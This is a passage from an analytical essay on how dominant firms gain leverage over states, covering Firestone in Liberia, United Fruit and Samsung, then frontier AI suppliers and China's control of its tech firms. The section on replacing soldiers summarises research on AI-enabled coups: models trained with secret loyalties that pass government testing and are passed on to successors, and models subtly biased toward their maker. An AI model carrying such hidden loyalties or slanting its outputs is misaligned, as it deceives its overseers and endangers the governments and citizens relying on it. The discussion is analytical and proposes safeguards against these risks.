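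Firestone also insisted that Liberia borrow $5 million from a company he had set up for the purpose. Liberia Past and Present's *The Firestone loan* explains that he wanted the government to pay off its European creditors so that no European power could use an unpaid debt as an excuse to intervene. The loan ran for 40 years at 7 percent and replaced debts of about $2 million, most of which carried 5 percent or less. Interest on the full $5 million would have been $350,000 a year, nearly six times the rent on a full million acres. A financial adviser appointed by the American government had to approve the budget every year, and Liberia could not borrow elsewhere without the lender's written consent.

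On paper, this went further than anything United Fruit had in Guatemala, because it covered the whole budget. But the company still depended on Liberian officials to find workers, and a labour scandal soon forced several of those officials from office. In 1930 a League of Nations commission reported that senior Liberians, including the vice president, had used soldiers to round up men and ship them to plantations on the Spanish island of Fernando Po. The commission did not find that Firestone had knowingly used forced labour, though chiefs who supplied workers on government orders had often coerced those workers. President King and his vice president resigned that December, and American and European diplomats discussed putting the country under foreign control.

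The new president, Edwin Barclay, had negotiated the Firestone agreements as secretary of state. With rubber prices and government revenue collapsing, Liberia suspended payments on the loan in December 1932. Firestone pressed for American intervention, but Washington would not send a warship. The League proposed foreign administrators, but Barclay kept refusing terms that would have given them real power, and the League withdrew the plan in 1934. A year later Firestone agreed to lower the interest rate to 5 percent and to let Liberia pay its basic running costs before making loan payments.

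Liberia was still poor and badly administered, yet it had forced its creditor to accept worse terms. Rubber trees take about seven years to yield, so Firestone had spent millions on plantations that were only beginning to produce. The company could not move the trees, and it had no soldiers of its own.

Charles Taylor's rebels overran Firestone's main plantation in 1990, during Liberia's civil war. ProPublica describes how company executives later drove through armed checkpoints to reach him. In 1992 Firestone agreed to pay taxes to his rebel administration, and over the following year it handed over more than $2.3 million in cash, cheques and food. Taylor used the plantation as a base for an attack on the capital in October 1992. Firestone had become an important source of money for a man trying to seize the state, as Zemurray had been in 1911. Unlike Zemurray, who had chosen his rebel,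 Firestone was dealing with one who already held its plantation and could set conditions for resuming work there.

### Why the bargain was slow to change

Liberia's success in the 1930s fits an idea that the economist Raymond Vernon later called the obsolescing bargain. Suppose a mine would cost $100 million to open and then earn $20 million a year. Before building it, the company can refuse any tax that leaves it with less than, say, $12 million a year. Once the mine is open, the $100 million has been spent, and the company would rather keep $2 million a year than leave with nothing. The government can therefore demand far more than it could at the start. By then it also knows how profitable the mine is, and its own people may have learned to run it.

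By this reasoning, Guatemala should have obtained better terms soon after 1908, when Keith finished the railway. Getting them took decades, partly because much of the banana business was outside the country. United Fruit owned refrigerated ships and had customers in the United States, so a government that seized a plantation would still have needed someone to carry and sell a fruit that rots within weeks. The company also had plantations in several countries and could expand in one while punishing another. Few Guatemalans had experience running the whole operation, and a dictator who received loans or shares had little reason to train more.

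American support made it riskier for host governments to demand more from United Fruit. American warships often appeared off Honduras during revolts and strikes, and after the 1954 coup in Guatemala every government in the region knew that expropriation might lead to its overthrow. In Vernon's model the company can only threaten to leave, but United Fruit's hosts also had to consider what the United States might do to them. The US government could withhold this protection, as Firestone had found in the 1930s.

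Bucheli (2008), in *Multinational corporations, totalitarian regimes and economic nationalism*, argues that Central American dictators supported United Fruit only as long as it gave their countries economic stability. When it no longer could, they sided with its workers and demanded a larger share of the profits. Several governments imposed export taxes on bananas in 1974. United Brands, as the company was then called, agreed to pay Honduras's president, Oswaldo López Arellano, $1.25 million, and the same amount later, to lower the tax. The company's home regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, exposed the bribe, and the Honduran army removed López Arellano in April 1975.

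Firestone's concession has lasted longer, though on a smaller scale. The amended contract published by OpenLandContracts covers about 119,000 acres of production area and runs until 2041.

### Buying AI from one foreign firm

Small and poor states now buy AI, cloud computing and satellite internet from companies with far more money and technical staff than they have. In 2025 Estonia arranged for its secondary school pupils to use a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and El Salvador agreed with Elon Musk's xAI to put the Grok chatbot in public schools with more than a million pupils. Rwanda signed an agreement with Anthropic in early 2026 that covers health and education. Estonia has one of the most capable digital administrations in the world, so it could probably change supplier without much trouble. None of the three agreements gives a company anything like Firestone's hold over a national budget.

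Home governments still help their companies abroad. Lesotho licensed Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, in April 2025 while trying to avoid a threatened 50 percent American tariff. American diplomats reported that its government hoped the licence would be seen as a sign of goodwill. A country in that position negotiates with both the company and Washington at once, much as Liberia did in 1926.

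Nigeria's dispute with Twitter shows how much power a state can have over a foreign technology company. In June 2021 Twitter deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened separatists. Days later the government suspended the service and ordered telephone companies to block it. Many Nigerians got around the block. The government lifted the suspension after seven months, when Twitter had largely accepted its demands, which included registering in Nigeria and paying tax there. A West African regional court later ruled that the suspension had been unlawful.

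Twitter had hardly any property in Nigeria to seize, so the obsolescing bargain does not explain why it gave way. The government controlled access to a market of more than 200 million people, and no ministry needed Twitter to do its work. Liberia has fewer than six million people, so threatening to block an AI developer's chatbot would give it much less leverage. If the developer's systems also processed Liberia's customs declarations, suspending the developer would stop the government's own income within days.

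With AI, bargaining power may shift toward the firm over time, the opposite of what Vernon described. A firm that runs its models in data centres abroad can switch them off remotely and has few assets in the country that the government could seize. The state makes the investment that cannot be recovered when it retrains its staff, moves its records and lets go of the clerks who used to do the work. The supplier becomes harder to replace each year, so it can ask for more when the contract comes up for renewal. A government would do best to settle prices, access to its data and the right to change supplier before it begins, while it can still walk away.

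A government can depend on a company in this way without being informally ruled by it. A company that supplies every school has great power over one sector, and may influence what children learn, but ministers can still raise taxes and command the police without it. United Fruit had similar power over bananas. Its railway and ports gave it influence well beyond them, but it could neither save Ubico nor stop Arbenz's land reform without Washington's help. Zemurray came closer to ruling in 1911, when he replaced a president, but he wanted land and tax exemptions and showed little interest in running the rest of the country.

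If a poor government moved its tax collection, payroll and police records onto systems that only one AI firm could run, that firm could go from one kind of power to the other without asking for anything new. A finance ministry can gauge its dependence by working out whether it could still pay soldiers and teachers in the month after the firm left.

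## Samsung and the South Korean state

South Korea has a capable tax office, a large army and plenty of engineers, all of which Honduras and Liberia lacked. It ranks in the 91st percentile for government effectiveness in the 2023 figures that Ismail uses. Yet one company is so important to its economy that South Koreans sometimes call the country the "Republic of Samsung". Samsung is the best known of the chaebol, family-controlled conglomerates that each work in many industries. Lee Byung-chul founded it as a trading company in 1938, and his son Lee Kun-hee and grandson Lee Jae-yong led it after him. Samsung is the closest existing case of one dominant firm in a rich democracy, though its relationship with the state began under a dictator who controlled the banks.

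### Loans and export targets

General Park Chung-hee seized power in May 1961 and ruled until 1979. His government controlled the banks and so decided which companies could grow. In 1964 informal lenders charged about 61 percent interest a year, which made a cheap bank loan valuable. According to David Kang's *Crony Capitalism* (2002), nine chaebol, including Samsung, received 38 percent of all bank lending that year. Borrowers in the 1960s usually paid 10 to 20 percent of a loan back to politicians.

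Park also set export targets and reviewed progress with ministers and businessmen every month. Companies that exported more could borrow more. The economist Alice Amsden saw this as the key to South Korea's growth, because the state gave subsidies only in exchange for results. Kang doubts that the state enforced this bargain. One employee in a chaebol chairman's office told him that the company made up the trade figures it reported. In 1979 the country's car factories were running at less than half their capacity. When many firms could not pay their debts in 1972, Park froze their high-interest private loans and replaced them with long-term bank loans, which most helped the companies that had borrowed most recklessly.

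### Mutual hostages

Kang argues that the state and the chaebol were "mutual hostages". Each could seriously harm the other, but would also suffer badly itself, so they colluded.

Debt made the chaebol vulnerable to the government. Between 1971 and 1980 the thirty largest owed 3.66 won for every won of their own capital. At that ratio, losing just over a fifth of the value of its assets would make a group insolvent, and officials could cause such a loss by calling in its loans. The government was also vulnerable to the chaebol because they were so large. By 1975 the top five produced 7.1 percent of the economy outside agriculture, and the top twenty 14.7 percent. Cutting off their credit would have caused unemployment and unrest, so businessmen did not believe that Park would cut them all off.

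Park's first confrontation with business followed this pattern. In 1961 his government arrested businessmen or seized their assets for getting rich illegally. It then let the thirteen with the largest fines travel abroad to look for loans. Many of the accused agreed to build factories and hand over shares in them to cover their fines, but when the factories were ready, they paid in cash and kept the shares.

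In Kang's account, this balance limited how much either side could steal. The Philippines had no such balance, so whoever held power, first the old families and then Marcos, could plunder freely. The South Korean elite was also smaller and more stable, so the same people expected to deal with each other for years. But Kang also points to the threat from North Korea, which made Park need a growing economy to survive. With only two countries to compare, nobody can tell how much of South Korea's growth came from the balance and how much from fear of invasion.

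The government and the chaebol did not always have equal power over each other. In 1985 the head of Kukje, the seventh-largest chaebol, offended President Chun Doo-hwan by refusing to make large donations to his favoured organisations. The banks stopped honouring Kukje's cheques, and the group, which had 38,000 employees, was bankrupt within weeks. Other companies took over its businesses. The government needed the chaebol collectively, but it could destroy one of them if others could run its factories.

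### Elections and the price of influence

Mass protests in 1987 forced Chun to allow a free presidential election. Kang argues that democracy strengthened the chaebol, because more politicians now needed their money and none of them could threaten a company as Park or Chun had. In 1981, National Assembly candidates used to say that a billion won would win a seat and 900 million would lose it. By 1992, the figures had risen to two billion and one billion. Hyundai's founder said that he had personally given about 1 billion won a year to Park, 5 billion to Chun and 10 billion to Chun's elected successor, Roh Tae-woo.

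These sums are not adjusted for inflation, and the economy had also grown a great deal. Kang's most dramatic comparison, in which companies' semi-compulsory donations rise a thousandfold between the 1980s and the 1990s, seems to rest on a mislabelled table. If the labels were right, the total sales of South Korean companies in 1980 would have been only 46 billion won, about six times what Hyundai alone gave to one government campaign in the early 1970s. The donation figures are probably in billions of won rather than millions, in which case the huge increase disappears.

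There is better evidence that the government found it harder to refuse Samsung. It had kept the company out of the car industry, which already had too many factories. Before the 1992 presidential election, Samsung promised to build a car plant near Pusan, the home town of the candidate Kim Young-sam, and received a licence early in his presidency. The plant cost more than $1 billion, but Samsung sold only about 60,000 cars, mostly to its own employees.

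Businessmen also had to bribe more people under democracy. One told Kang that he had needed more than 100 bribes to build a factory, whereas under the dictators a payment at the top had been enough. This fits selectorate theory's claim that a firm must persuade more people in a democracy, but each of those people had less power than Park to make demands on a chaebol.

The financial crisis of 1997 then changed how much power each side had over the other. The government let Daewoo, one of the largest groups, collapse in 1999, which showed that size did not guarantee a rescue. Samsung reduced its debts and increasingly paid for its expansion out of profits, so it no longer needed the state's loans. The state needed Samsung's exports and taxes more than ever. Officials could still put pressure on Samsung through prosecutors, tax inspectors and regulators, and the national pension fund owned large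 blocks of its shares.

### How large Samsung is

Samsung Electronics, the group's main company, exported goods worth $200.9 billion between July 2025 and June 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics wins record $200b export award amid AI memory boom* (2026). SK hynix, its main domestic rival in memory chips, exported $70.9 billion. Semiconductors made up 48 percent of South Korea's exports in the first twenty days of September 2026, according to Park Han-sol's *KOSPI regains 7,000 as Samsung Electronics shares surge on record chip exports* (2026).

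In June 2026, however, SK hynix became the most valuable company on the main South Korean stock exchange, ending Samsung Electronics' 25-year lead, as Jun (2026) reported in *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom*. The government therefore has a second national champion in the same industry. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, so the higher valuation does not mean that SK hynix produced more than Samsung.

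Samsung Electronics produces a smaller share of South Korea's gross domestic product (GDP) than the ratio of its sales to GDP, which journalists often cite. In 2024 its sales were about 301 trillion won, equal to nearly 12 percent of GDP. But GDP counts only value added, which is what a company's output is worth minus what it bought from others. If a manufacturer spends $600 on parts and sells a phone for $1,000, it has added $400. The suppliers added the rest, possibly in another country. Samsung also makes many of its phones in Vietnam and India, and the value added there counts toward those countries' GDP.

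Kang's figures, which use value added, show the Samsung group's share of gross national product (a measure similar to GDP) rising from 1.2 percent in 1986 to 3.1 percent in 1995. The research firm CEO Score put Samsung Electronics' "economic contribution" in 2025 at 177 trillion won, according to the Thai news site RYT9, but that figure includes payments to suppliers, so it counts other companies' work.

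### The succession and the merger of 2015

Lee Kun-hee had a heart attack in May 2014 and never returned to work. His son Lee Jae-yong owned less than 1 percent of Samsung Electronics, and inheritance tax would take up to 60 percent of what his father left him. He owned 23.2 percent of Cheil Industries, a fashion and theme-park company that also held a large stake in Samsung's life insurer. But he had no shares in Samsung C&T, another group company, which owned about 4 percent of Samsung Electronics. In May 2015 Cheil and Samsung C&T announced a merger, which Law360's *South Korea Ordered To Pay Elliott $48M In Samsung Dispute* values at $8 billion.

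The terms gave C&T's shareholders 0.35 of a Cheil share for each of their own. South Korean law bases such ratios on recent share prices, and C&T's price was low at the time. The American hedge fund Elliott, which owned about 7 percent of C&T, objected that C&T's investments in other Samsung companies alone were worth more than the terms valued all of C&T. Lee ended up with 16.5 percent of the merged company. At a ratio of 0.95, which the shareholder advisory firm ISS considered fair, he would have had about 11 percent.

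The merger needed two-thirds of the votes at C&T's shareholder meeting. The National Pension Service, which invests the retirement savings of most South Koreans, owned 11.2 percent of C&T and was its largest shareholder. It normally sent difficult votes to a committee of outside experts. This time an internal committee decided, and eight of its twelve members supported the merger. Courts later found that the health minister, who oversaw the fund, had illegally pressed its officials to approve the merger. They sentenced him and the fund's chief investment officer to two and a half years in prison each.

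The merger passed on 17 July 2015 with 69.5 percent of the votes cast, on a turnout of about 84 percent. Without the pension service's shares, support would have been just under 65 percent, and the merger would have failed. Eight committee members had therefore decided who would control the largest company in a democratic country.

### The president's friend

Park Geun-hye, the dictator's daughter, was president at the time. Eight days after the vote, she met Lee Jae-yong privately and complained that Samsung was doing too little for equestrian sport. In August 2015 Samsung signed a contract with a German company owned by Choi Soon-sil, Park's old friend, who held no public office. Samsung then paid for horses and training for Choi's daughter. It also gave money to a winter sports centre linked to Choi's niece, and 20.4 billion won to two foundations that Choi controlled.

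Journalists exposed Choi's influence in the autumn of 2016, and hundreds of thousands of people gathered in Seoul week after week. The National Assembly impeached Park Geun-hye in December by 234 votes to 56, and the Constitutional Court removed her from office in March 2017. The court held that she had violated companies' property rights by making them pay for the foundations, which makes the companies look more like victims than captors of the state. Lee's lawyers made the same argument in his defence.

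The criminal courts accepted it only in part. They did not treat Samsung's gifts to the two foundations as bribes, but in 2019 the Supreme Court held that Samsung had implicitly asked the president for help with the succession. The final judgment put the bribes at 8.6 billion won (about $7.8 million). Nobody has proved that this money bought the pension service's vote, which took place before most of the payments. Lee's two criminal cases went as follows.

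| Date | Case | Outcome for Lee Jae-yong |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Bribery | Five years in prison |
| February 2018 | Bribery, on appeal | Two and a half years, suspended; Lee goes free |
| August 2019 | Bribery, Supreme Court | New trial |
| January 2021 | Bribery, new trial | Two and a half years; Lee returns to prison |
| August 2021 | Bribery | Parole under President Moon Jae-in |
| August 2022 | Bribery | Pardon by President Yoon Suk-yeol |
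| February 2024 | Fraud in the merger | Acquittal on all charges |
| February 2025 | Fraud in the merger, on appeal | Acquittal upheld |
| July 2025 | Fraud in the merger, Supreme Court | Acquittal final |

Lee spent about a year and a half in prison altogether. In the second case, prosecutors accused him of manipulating share prices and accounts to push the merger through, but the courts found no proof. In October 2026 a Seoul court also rejected a damages claim by small C&T shareholders. It found that the merger ratio was lawful and that the merger was hard to regard as an unfair deal for Lee's benefit (Seoul Shinmun, 2026). The shareholders had waited six years and eight months for this first ruling (Herald Business, 2026).

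Elliott did better by suing the government. In 2023 an international tribunal awarded it $48.5 million plus interest. A British court annulled the award in February 2026, ruling that the pension service was not an organ of the state under the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States. The same three arbitrators found the government liable again that September, and in October the government stopped contesting the case. With interest and costs, it owes Elliott about $113 million, according to the news site iNews24 (2026), and the public will pay. Officials broke the law to help the merger, but South Korean courts consider the merger itself lawful, and Lee keeps control of Samsung.

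### Samsung and the government since 2025

Lee Jae-myung, who is not related to Samsung's Lee family, won the presidency in June 2025 after Yoon's failed attempt to impose martial law. In July his party and the opposition passed a law making company directors responsible to shareholders as well as to the company, a protection that C&T's small shareholders had lacked in 2015. A second law, in August, made it easier for minority shareholders in large companies to elect directors. Business groups had lobbied against both changes.

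Yet the government has also worked closely with Samsung. Lee Jae-yong joined the business delegation to Washington during tariff talks in August 2025, and that November Samsung promised to invest 450 trillion won at home over five years. A law supporting the chip industry passed in early 2026, but without the exemption from the 52-hour workweek limit that chipmakers wanted for their researchers. In December 2026 President Lee appeared at Samsung Electronics' export award ceremony and promised to help exporters open new markets, The Korea Herald reported. His government seems willing to overrule Samsung on shareholders' and workers' rights, but not to risk its exports.

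### Punished, or too important to punish

South Korea punished both sides of the affair. Voters and protesters brought down a president, who received a 20-year sentence for her crimes. A minister went to prison, and the head of the country's most important company went to prison twice. The courts have remained willing to jail powerful people, which no court could have done to Suharto. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for Yoon, the president who had pardoned Lee, according to China Daily's *ROK Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* (2026). Ismail argues that capture is easier to expose where institutions are strong, because the captor has to work through official procedures. The pension service's records are consistent with this argument.

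But the punishments did not last. Yoon's government said the 2022 pardon was needed to help the country overcome an economic crisis. Lee Kun-hee had been pardoned twice, in 1997 for bribing Roh and in 2009 for tax evasion and breach of trust. Courts later found that President Lee Myung-bak had granted the second pardon in return for bribes from Samsung. Convictions may do little to deter a company that can expect pardons.

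The pardons are weaker evidence of capture than they seem. Presidents have also pardoned the heads of SK and Hyundai, as well as former presidents Park Geun-hye and Lee Myung-bak, who were not running companies. Polls in 2022 showed that a large majority of South Koreans wanted Lee Jae-yong pardoned. Nobody has shown that the president received anything for the 2022 pardon, unlike the one in 2009, so it seems to reflect the country's dependence on Samsung more than capture.

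Researchers could test whether South Korea is lenient towards Samsung in particular or towards the elite in general by comparing people convicted of bribery or embezzlement on a similar scale. If executives of the most economically important companies served less of their sentences than equally rich people from unimportant companies, economic importance would be the likely reason. If politicians and minor tycoons were treated just as leniently, Samsung's size would explain little. The rise of SK hynix offers another test, because a government that can rely on another chipmaker should be more willing to punish Samsung's leaders.

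Pardons also leave the rules unchanged. Ismail cites the political scientist Jong-sung You, who argues that anti-corruption reforms pushed Samsung away from bribery and towards shaping the laws on corporate governance, tax and inheritance. The Lee family failed to escape inheritance tax and agreed in 2021 to pay more than 12 trillion won, one of the largest such bills anywhere, but insurance law still favours Samsung. It limits how much an insurer may invest in related companies but values those shares at their original purchase price. Samsung's life insurer bought its stake in Samsung Electronics decades ago, so it can keep a holding worth many times the limit at today's prices. Three successive National Assemblies, the last of which ended in 2024, let bills to close this gap lapse. Records of who lobbied against those bills and what the legislators received would be better evidence of capture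 than another pardon.

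## How a frontier AI firm differs from earlier captors

A frontier AI firm, meaning a developer of the most capable models, might do much of the government's own work, which would make it harder to get rid of than earlier captors. Suharto's cronies and Russia's magnates did not do that work, and neither does Samsung. If Samsung closed tomorrow, South Korea would fall into a deep recession, but its ministries could still collect taxes and its generals could still command the army. A frontier AI firm would also have its own weaknesses, because it needs chips and data centres that some governments can cut off, and it currently has close rivals.

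### Doing the government's work

An American government agency usually comes to depend on a technology company one contract at a time. The agency hands over a task that the company does better, and then can't easily take it back. This dependence gives the company political influence, which it uses to win the next contract. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) calls this the "privatization-dependency loop". Späth and Molinero Junior write that United Fruit's executives complained about Washington bureaucrats, whereas technology companies now often supply the systems the bureaucracy runs on.

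AI makes it harder to change supplier. An agency that leaves a cloud provider has to move its data and rewrite some software. If it replaces an AI model, it also has to check the new model's assessments of benefit claims or intelligence reports and redesign the procedures built around the old one. Some companies have offered agencies cheap or free access to their models, which makes sense if they expect to earn the money back once the agencies can't easily leave.

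SpaceX is the best example of this leverage. It launched 83 percent of the world's spacecraft in 2024, many of them its own satellites, and NASA relies on its Dragon capsule to reach the International Space Station. When President Donald Trump threatened Elon Musk's government contracts in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission Dragon, though he backed down within hours. Späth and Molinero Junior point out that Musk's government income grew along with his political influence. But that income would also have grown if SpaceX were just the cheapest supplier, and they report that the company had cut launch costs elevenfold.

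Officials sometimes notice the danger and act on it. The Pentagon will own and control the satellite network it has ordered from SpaceX. The CIA bought cloud services from Amazon alone in 2013 but divided its next big contract, in 2020, among five companies.

### Control from a distance

United Fruit could not take its railway out of the country, but an AI supplier can withdraw its service within minutes, refuse particular requests, or change how a model behaves. Ukraine's army met a similar refusal when it asked Musk to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. According to Bremmer, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Späth and Molinero Junior describe Musk as turning the service off, which would be a greater power than declining to extend it. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, expects that AI companies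 could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation.

A company that openly cuts off one government warns all its other customers to look for an alternative. It takes less risk by quietly changing a model. Guatemalan planters could see what United Fruit charged for freight, but an official may never notice that an updated model has begun to describe its maker's preferred regulations slightly more favourably.

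Segal notes that the companies hold most of the knowledge about what their models can and cannot do. In Vernon's obsolescing bargain, a government slowly learns the foreign firm's business, but officials who learn how one AI model behaves may find that its successor behaves differently. Britain and the United States have set up institutes that test advanced models, so both governments depend less on what companies tell them. Few other governments could do this testing themselves.

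### Replacing the people who could refuse

Guatemala's army mostly declined to fight for Arbenz in 1954, and part of the Philippine army turned against Marcos in 1986. Both rulers lost power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that rulers and plotters have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and that enough refusals could stop them. AI that could do those jobs would remove this check. The report describes three ways a small group could exploit that.

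A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. These systems would carry out orders that a human soldier might refuse, such as firing on a crowd or arresting a judge.

An AI company's leaders could also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to serve them while it appeared to serve its buyer. The government would test the model, find nothing wrong and install it throughout the armed forces. If the model helped develop its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models with hidden harmful behaviours that survived standard safety training, so part of this is technically possible. They did not show that anyone could hide something as complicated as political loyalty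 from a determined inspector.

The third danger is that a few people at a company, or the officials supervising it, might have exclusive access to a model much more capable than anyone else's. They could set huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, cyberattacks or weapons before the rest of the government knew what the model could do.

Fully obedient systems strengthen the ruler, who may then need the firm less, while systems secretly loyal to the firm strengthen the firm. If the systems that drafted laws and briefed ministers were slightly biased towards their maker's interests, the firm could come close to informal rule without a coup.

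The argument depends on AI that can replace most soldiers and officials, and on a government willing to hand over command without keeping people who could stop the machines. It is also stronger when there is a single supplier, because an army that used systems from three competing firms would be much harder to subvert. Davidson and colleagues propose that government AI should follow the law rather than any one person, that independent experts should check it for secret loyalties, and that several public bodies should have access to the best models. A parliament could insist on all three. A personalist ruler would probably reject the rule about obeying the law and would have few independent experts to look for loyalties hidden from him, so the ruler most eager for obedient machines may be the easiest to deceive.

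### What governments can cut off

Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a government that wanted to restrain AI development would therefore know where to intervene. The centres also use too much electricity to hide. Singh and Reuel suggest that a state could discipline an AI company just by threatening to disconnect it from the grid.

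Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each part of the supply chain is using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all the market shares and multiplies the total by 10,000. Five equal firms would score 2,000 (5 × 0.2² × 10,000), and a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800.

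| Part of the supply chain | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of advanced AI models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |
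| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

AI developers are the least concentrated group in the table. The irreplaceable suppliers, and the states that control them, are further up the supply chain. The Netherlands could hurt an AI company more by stopping ASML's exports than most larger countries could with any law. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing an input altogether, not paying more for it. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 1 percent to that cost, but the chip couldn't be made without it.

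A government's power to cut off a firm's chips and electricity has limits. A chip shortage would delay a company's next model for much longer than it would disable the current one because, as Barnett notes, a few chips are enough to run a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 to train. A government that had moved its tax collection onto a firm's systems would also hurt itself by cutting off their electricity. Barnett writes that governments could lose their ability to restrain AI through society's dependence on it or through the political influence of AI companies, and he rates the dependence as harder to reverse.

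The firm also relies on its staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. A government that seized an AI company could face the same threat. So could a chief executive who wanted to build secret loyalties into the firm's AI systems, because some engineers would have to help and others would have to keep quiet. If AI systems take over most of the research, employees will lose much of this power.

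### Is any AI firm dominant?

As of late 2026, no AI firm is dominant in the sense of being too far ahead to replace. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of broadly similar ability. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese and some months behind.

Akimitsu's index of 1,150 for the use of AI models is equivalent to a market of almost nine equal firms. It probably makes the market look more competitive than it is for governments. The figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models, so they leave out many customers who are tied to one supplier. Concentration by country is much higher. Akimitsu's index for the nationality of frontier developers rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

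How much protection an open-weight model gives depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that British and American government testers assessed one such model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. In a harder test of exploiting browser flaws, it never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did in about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap.

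Armed forces are likely to become dependent on a leading AI firm before civilian ministries do, even if the firm's lead is short. An army or a cyber defence agency faces opponents who may have the newest model. A tax office could manage quite well with a model several months old, because tax returns do not get harder to process when someone else buys a better one.

Several developments could make a firm dominant. If AI did most AI research, the leader might improve faster than its rivals and turn a three-month lead into one of several years. Rivals might run out of money, since the cost of training the most advanced models has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A government could also create a monopoly by banning open-weight models or by licensing only one supplier, as Suharto did with flour.

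A firm could become irreplaceable in one country without any of this. Even if ten equally good developers compete worldwide, a government that has relied on one of them to run its payroll, courts and border control for a decade cannot easily switch to another. This second route to dominance seems more likely in the near future, especially in states with few engineers of their own.

### Home states and host states

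The country where an AI company is based has far more power over it than the countries that buy its services do. The home state's police can enter its offices and its courts can jail its executives. The state can also seize the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Barnett puts the size of the top open models' weights at around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But a seized model soon falls behind unless the state can keep the people who would build the next one.

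A host state can tax the company, block its service or buy from someone else, but it usually has little to seize. It also has to worry about the company's home government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models down worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies and public bodies in allied states were cut off without notice and had no remedy under their contracts. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026).

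A country that runs its hospitals on an American model could therefore lose access if either the company or Washington decided to cut it off. Technology companies now sell "sovereign AI" packages that promise buyers more control, for example by storing data locally (surveyed in Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*). Local storage is little help if the model still needs its maker's permission to run. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states cannot train frontier models but could run open-weight ones on their own computers, share facilities with their neighbours and negotiate guarantees of access.

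Singh and Reuel note that companies can threaten to move abroad to escape regulation. The threat is weaker from a frontier developer, because it can't easily move its data centres and its home state can forbid it to export its models.

### Rival forecasts

Ian Bremmer, who founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks AI may make closed political systems more stable than open ones. He used to describe openness and stability as following a J-curve, in which closed dictatorships are fairly stable, mature democracies are more stable, and countries in between are most likely to break down. In an article in Nepali Times, he predicts that AI will at first weaken both dictatorships and democracies but later favour closed systems, because governments or companies with the best data and models will be able to watch and steer everyone else. He offers no measurements to support this.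 A dictatorship might also become more stable against its citizens while its ruler became more dependent on the company supplying its AI.

In the same article, Bremmer expects the United States to drift towards a system in which a few technology owners have growing influence over public life, while China's Communist Party stays in charge of the country's companies. Späth and Molinero Junior fear something similar for the United States. If they are right, democracies are more exposed to capture than single-party states, although the size of their electorates would suggest the opposite. Bremmer's proposed solution is for open models to win, which would also make any one firm easier to replace.

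Others expect states to keep control over AI firms. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026) predicts that AI companies will remain private in name while governments control how their most important technology is used, an outcome close to absorption. This prediction relies heavily on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) claims more broadly that governments have always taken control of the security uses of any civilian technology that changed the balance of power between states. Even if this is true, it doesn't rule out capture, since American arms makers work under strict government control and still lobby Congress successfully for contracts.

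Chesterman (2026) takes a middle position in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, arguing that states can still regulate markets, restrict chips and punish companies, but that a few firms decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. This view fits the present situation best, though it leaves open who would win a serious conflict.

The June 2026 order is the strongest evidence so far that a home state can overrule a leading AI developer. Anthropic shut down its best models the day the order came. But its American customers could turn to OpenAI or Google in the meantime, and the government did not need Anthropic's best models to pay its soldiers. Washington would have found the order much harder to give if it had needed them for that.

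## China and the subordination of its technology firms

China is the only country apart from the United States with several AI developers near the frontier, and its government controls them much more tightly. In 2020 the Chinese Communist Party stopped a company's share offering, which would have been the largest in history, days after the company's founder criticised financial regulators. In 2026 the party undid the sale of an AI company that had already moved to Singapore. Yet Chinese technology firms have also shaped national policy. In 2023, for example, the government weakened its draft rules on AI after they complained. The firms seem to have very little influence unless the party's leaders already want something similar.

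### Why the party is hard to capture

The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members and fills nearly every important public job, including those of provincial governors, senior judges and the heads of the big state banks. The army answers to the party, not the government. An American company can take the president to court or back the other side at the next election, but a Chinese company that falls out with the leadership faces judges, bankers and police chiefs who all owe their careers to the party. Bribing one of them buys only temporary protection, because the party can dismiss or jail that official.

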